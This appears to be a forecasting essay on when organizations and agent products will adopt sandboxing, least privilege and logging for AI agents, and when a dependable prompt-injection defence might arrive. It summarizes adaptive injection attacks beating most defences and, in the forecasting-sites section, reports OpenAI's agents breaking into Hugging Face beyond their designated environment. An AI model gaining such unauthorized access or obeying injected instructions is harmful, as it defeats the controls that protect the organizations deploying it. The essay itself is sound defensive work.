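The question about organizations covers those with over 1,000 employees that run agents able to change data or systems. The question is when more than half of these organizations will enforce isolation, least privilege and logging on most of those agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends these safeguards for every deployment, along with cleaning an agent's inputs and outputs. Cleaning is left out here because it mainly protects against prompt injection, which has its own question.

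Least privilege needs a clear test, because nobody can say exactly how little access an agent needs. A workable test is whether an organization has allow-lists. Zorz describes an allow-list as a short written list of the systems and data an agent may access and the actions it may take, enforced from outside the agent.

The closest existing measure is in VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, a June 2026 survey of 107 organizations with more than 100 employees. It found that 49% enforced limited permissions while agents ran, 47% monitored their activity, and 30% isolated their highest-risk agents. Among organizations with more than 1,000 employees, only 20% isolated them. In a later wave, covered in VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*, 65% enforced permissions, 18% isolated agents, and only 8% did both.

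Those swings are too large to be real changes in so short a time. The June sample was self-selected, and only about 36 of its organizations had more than 1,000 employees, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The forecast should therefore count a majority as reached only when two successive surveys find one, and should use the date of the first. Both surveys should have the same wording and include at least 300 large organizations. Zeltser and Yu publish their survey questions and data, so they or someone else could add the right questions and repeat the survey.

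For products, the question is when more than half of 30 widely used agents will, by default, give new customers a sandbox, no access beyond what the customer grants, and a log of every action. These are the agents that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined at the end of 2025. Nine had documented sandboxing, eight limited what their tools could do, and ten showed detailed traces of their actions, so at most eight had all three.

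Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had made public and didn't test the products, so an undocumented sandbox counts as no sandbox. Later editions of the index could settle the question, as long as someone applies the 2025 selection rules, which the researchers had changed substantially since the 2024 edition.

The injection question requires a definition of "dependable". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except secret credentials. The agent must finish the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, so an agent that detects the attack and stops working has failed.

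This forecast can be tested against two thresholds. First, attackers must succeed on fewer than 1% of tasks in independent trials of a defence, and nobody may publish a way past it for a year. Second, more than half of large organizations must then use it on most of their agents. A perfect score on a fixed list of attacks isn't enough, because *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found prompt injection far from solved even though defences had scored almost perfectly on some benchmarks. Current products are far from the first threshold. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11% of 100 agents in commercial use withstood a single hostile document.

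### The plain base rate

Among past defences, the shortest lag was seven years, the median was 16 and the longest completed lag was 23. Lags of the same length starting in 2023 would end in 2030, 2039 and 2046. Counting from September 2022, when prompt injection got its name, makes each date a year earlier.

Only three or four years have passed, depending on the start date. Even firewalls took longer than that, so the elapsed time doesn't rule out any of the past lags or show whether agents are ahead of schedule.

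### A push in 2028

Suppose 20% of large organizations enforce all three safeguards at the start of 2028, when vendors or governments begin a serious push. If adoption then climbs at the rate of HTTPS, where k was 0.67 a year, the time to reach half is

(ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8)) ÷ 0.67 = 1.39 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 2.1 years

and the time to reach nine tenths is

(ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8)) ÷ 0.67 = 3.58 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 5.3 years.

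That would mean a majority in early 2030 and saturation in spring 2033.

A starting level of 20% is generous. VentureBeat's 8% covers only permissions and isolation, and requiring logs as well can only lower it. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that 12.5% of respondents to a survey by Salt Security, a vendor, fully tracked what their agents did. The research firm ETR found that 3% of organizations had put agent-specific controls in place broadly across their live systems. Adoption would take 1.6 years to rise from 8% to 20% at the HTTPS rate, so for 20% to be the right starting level, it would have to be rising that fast already.

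The HTTPS rate may also be optimistic, because a few giant sites accounted for much of the increase. Multi-factor authentication among workers at Okta's customers grew about half as fast, with a k of 0.34.

| Share at the start of 2028 | Growth rate | Half of large organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | HTTPS | Early 2030 |
| 10% | HTTPS | Spring 2031 |
| 20% | Multi-factor authentication | Early 2032 |
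| 10% | Multi-factor authentication | Mid-2034 |

### Weighing the two

To combine the base rate with the push, multiply each one's probability of a majority by a given year by how likely that scenario is:

P = w × P(with a push) + (1 − w) × P(base rate)

Here w is the probability of a push by about 2028 that reaches most large organizations. Vendors can easily switch on sandboxes and logs, but somebody still has to write each allow-list, and the pending laws mostly concern developers. A w of 40% seems reasonable, though it is a judgement.

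The base-rate forecast is 20% by the end of 2030, from the one in five chance of faster adoption than firewalls, and 50% by the end of 2039, from the median. The figures between those dates follow a straight line. With a push, one of the four cases in the table reaches half by the end of 2030 and three do by the end of 2033, which suggests 25% and 75% if all four are equally likely. The later figures in the column for a push are judgements that allow for the chance that it fails.

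| Majority by the end of | Base rate | With a push | w = 20% | w = 40% | w = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 25% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| 2033 | 30% | 75% | 39% | 48% | 57% |
| 2036 | 40% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2039 | 50% | 95% | 59% | 68% | 77% |

With w at 40%, the probability passes 50% in mid-2034. With w at 20%, it does so at the end of 2036, and with w at 60%, in spring 2033. Tripling w therefore moves the date by less than four years. It also hardly affects the chance of a majority by 2030, because even a successful push would have little time to work. The past defences also had pushes, mostly late ones, so the base rate describes the case where pushes for agents come no earlier than they used to.

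A rougher method gives a later date. Adding up the adjustments for vendors' defaults, early incidents and so on shortens the 16-year median to about eight years for isolation and logging, and to 14 for least privilege. That gives 2031 for the first two and 2037 for least privilege, and the later date applies because an organization needs all three safeguards. Combining these adjustments with the push would count vendors' defaults twice, so they work better as a check. They suggest that 2034 is more likely to be too early than too late.

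### When products will have safer defaults

Vendors have often taken a long time to change a default. After each threat was recognized, Cloudflare took seven years to switch on post-quantum encryption, Microsoft took 14 to switch on multi-factor authentication for new workplace customers and 16 to switch on the Windows firewall, and Facebook took 18 to switch on HTTPS. The median is 15 years. If safeguards for AI agents take that long, counting from 2023, they will become defaults in 2038.

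Agent products are already ahead of that pace. If eight of the 30 products had all three safeguards at the end of 2025 and adoption grew as fast as it did for HTTPS, more than half would have them in mid-2027. If only four had them, it would take until autumn 2028. At the slower rate of multi-factor authentication, the dates would be the end of 2028 and mid-2031. The median of these four dates is late 2028.

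Adding another year seems justified because makers of business products tend to leave safeguards to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 13 business platforms described optional guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. That moves the forecast to the end of 2029, a little later than vendors' past reactions to embarrassment would suggest. Microsoft changed the Windows default a year after Blaster, and Facebook changed its own default two and a half years after Firesheep. The same delays after the Hugging Face break-in would give a range of mid-2027 to early 2029.

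### The unknown wait for an injection defence

The histories suggest how long organizations would take to adopt a dependable defence against prompt injection, but not when researchers will find one, if they ever do.

Defences have improved recently. *SecPO* (October 2026) trains a model against attacks that keep adapting to it. The best of three leading adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against this model, compared with 94.0% against an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. That is still 13 times the 1% threshold, and the figure could rise once attackers study the new method. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes twelve earlier defences, most of which were first reported to stop nearly all attacks. When researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

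There is an even chance of a dependable defence by 2036 and a one in three chance that none ever meets the definition, though both figures are guesses. If a defence arrives in 2036 and spreads as quickly as firewalls did, majority adoption would take about five years and come in about 2041. A defence built into the models themselves could spread as post-quantum encryption did, in about three years, which would bring the date forward to about 2039. At the pace of HTTPS, majority adoption would come in 2059. Each year that the defence is delayed beyond 2036 would push all of these adoption dates back by a year.

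| Forecast | Computed | Judgement | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | Past lags, growth rates, the weighted average | 40% chance of a push, its start in 2028, the share by then, the odds in later years | Mid-2034 |
| Products | Growth from eight or four products out of 30 | An extra year for business products | End of 2029 |
| Injection defence | Five years from first product to majority | Even odds of a defence by 2036 | 2041 |

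### What others have predicted

Gartner (2026) gives the most optimistic published date for organizations. It predicted in March that more than half of enterprises would use AI security platforms by 2028. Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as a platform. In VentureBeat's June survey, 82% of respondents named controls from an AI or cloud provider as their main layer of protection, while only a few percent named any given specialist product. If the providers' controls count, Gartner's prediction may already have come true. An organization can also buy a platform without isolating its agents.

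Gartner doesn't expect the platforms to end security problems. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. In August, Gartner (2026) said that more than half of successful attacks on agents by 2029 would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. Both predictions are consistent with most organizations still lacking enforced safeguards at the end of the decade.

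Gartner also expects "guardian agents", AI systems that supervise other agents, to let more than 70% of companies drop about half of their existing systems for protecting agents by 2029, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). If so, many organizations would be replacing their safeguards just when the forecast shows adoption starting to climb.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Simon Willison (2026), who named prompt injection, predicted that this year sandboxing would be solved and coding agents would have their "Challenger disaster", a catastrophe after a long run of getting away with unsafe habits. He thought the sandboxing technology mostly existed but needed to become easier to use. VentureBeat's figures suggest that most organizations still don't isolate their riskiest agents. The Hugging Face break-in was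 serious, but it wasn't the injection attack he had in mind. Willison admits that he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months and has been wrong each time.

Few people forecast these questions on forecasting sites, and the sites' record so far is poor. In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median of July 2028 for an AI gaining access to systems outside its designated environment, with a quarter of the probability before 30 January 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two years before that median.

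Traders forecasting defences have erred in the other direction. *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* is a play-money market on whether a leading model that anyone can download will reliably resist both prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Before 2026 began, its seven traders put the chance at 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. The first date is weeks away, and researchers are still beating the most robust models they test. An earlier market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), followed a researcher's prediction of a solution within the year. The market's creator doubted that AI companies would deploy a solution immediately, because users resent overcautious models.

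A handful of traders is weak evidence, but it would not be surprising if people who follow AI closely expected harm to come later than it will and defences to come sooner. British officials have been more careful, and David C gives no date for a solution and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of a language model.

### Signs that should move the dates

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
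|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, the main AI providers switch on containment for existing business customers and require allow-lists, or a law compels large organizations to have all three safeguards | Organizations: two years earlier |
| Neither happens by the end of 2028 | Organizations: five years later |
| A large survey finds all three safeguards at 20% of large organizations by early 2028 | Organizations: one year earlier |
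| The share is still below 10% at the end of 2028 | Organizations: two years later |
| At least half of the 30 indexed products document a sandbox by the end of 2027 | Products: one year earlier |
| A leading vendor turns its safer defaults off again after complaints | Products: two years later; organizations: one year later |
| An injection defence passes both thresholds | Injection: five years after it passes |
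| No defence holds adaptive attackers below 5% by the end of 2030 | Injection: three years later |

The sizes of the first two moves are calculated. If a push becomes certain, w rises to 100% and the middle date for organizations is mid-2032, and if a push is ruled out, w falls to zero and the date is the end of 2039. The other sizes are judgements. The signs overlap, so their effects shouldn't simply be added up.

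Serious incidents at ordinary companies should move the forecast by at most one year. In VentureBeat's June survey, 52.6% of organizations with a confirmed incident planned to add or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of those with no incident. But only about 19 organizations had a confirmed incident, and a plan to buy a tool is weak evidence of a working sandbox. Even among organizations that had an incident and let agents share credentials, only about one in ten was considering a product to give agents separate identities.

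Rising spending on securing AI shouldn't change the forecast much either. Gartner expects it to grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028, but spending per agent will fall if the number of agents grows faster.

### Scoring the forecast

A standard way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better. Suppose half of large organizations have the safeguards in 2032. The forecasts for the end of 2030, 2033 and 2036 were 22%, 48% and 60%, so the score is

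(0.22² + 0.52² + 0.40²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16.

The score means little alone, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions were whether the sun would rise. The forecast should therefore be compared with another, and the obvious choice here is the plain base rate, which would score 0.30 in the same case. If there is still no majority at the end of 2036, the base rate will have the better score, 0.10 against 0.21, and allowing for a push will have made the forecast worse.

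Two earlier forecasts can test the same reasoning before the 2036 forecast is scored. There is a 50% chance that at least half of the 30 indexed products will document a sandbox by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance that at least 20% of large organizations will enforce all three safeguards by the end of 2028. Both probabilities are judgements based on the growth rates. If nobody runs a suitable survey or updates the index, the forecast goes unscored, because a lack of data would not show that the safeguards were absent.
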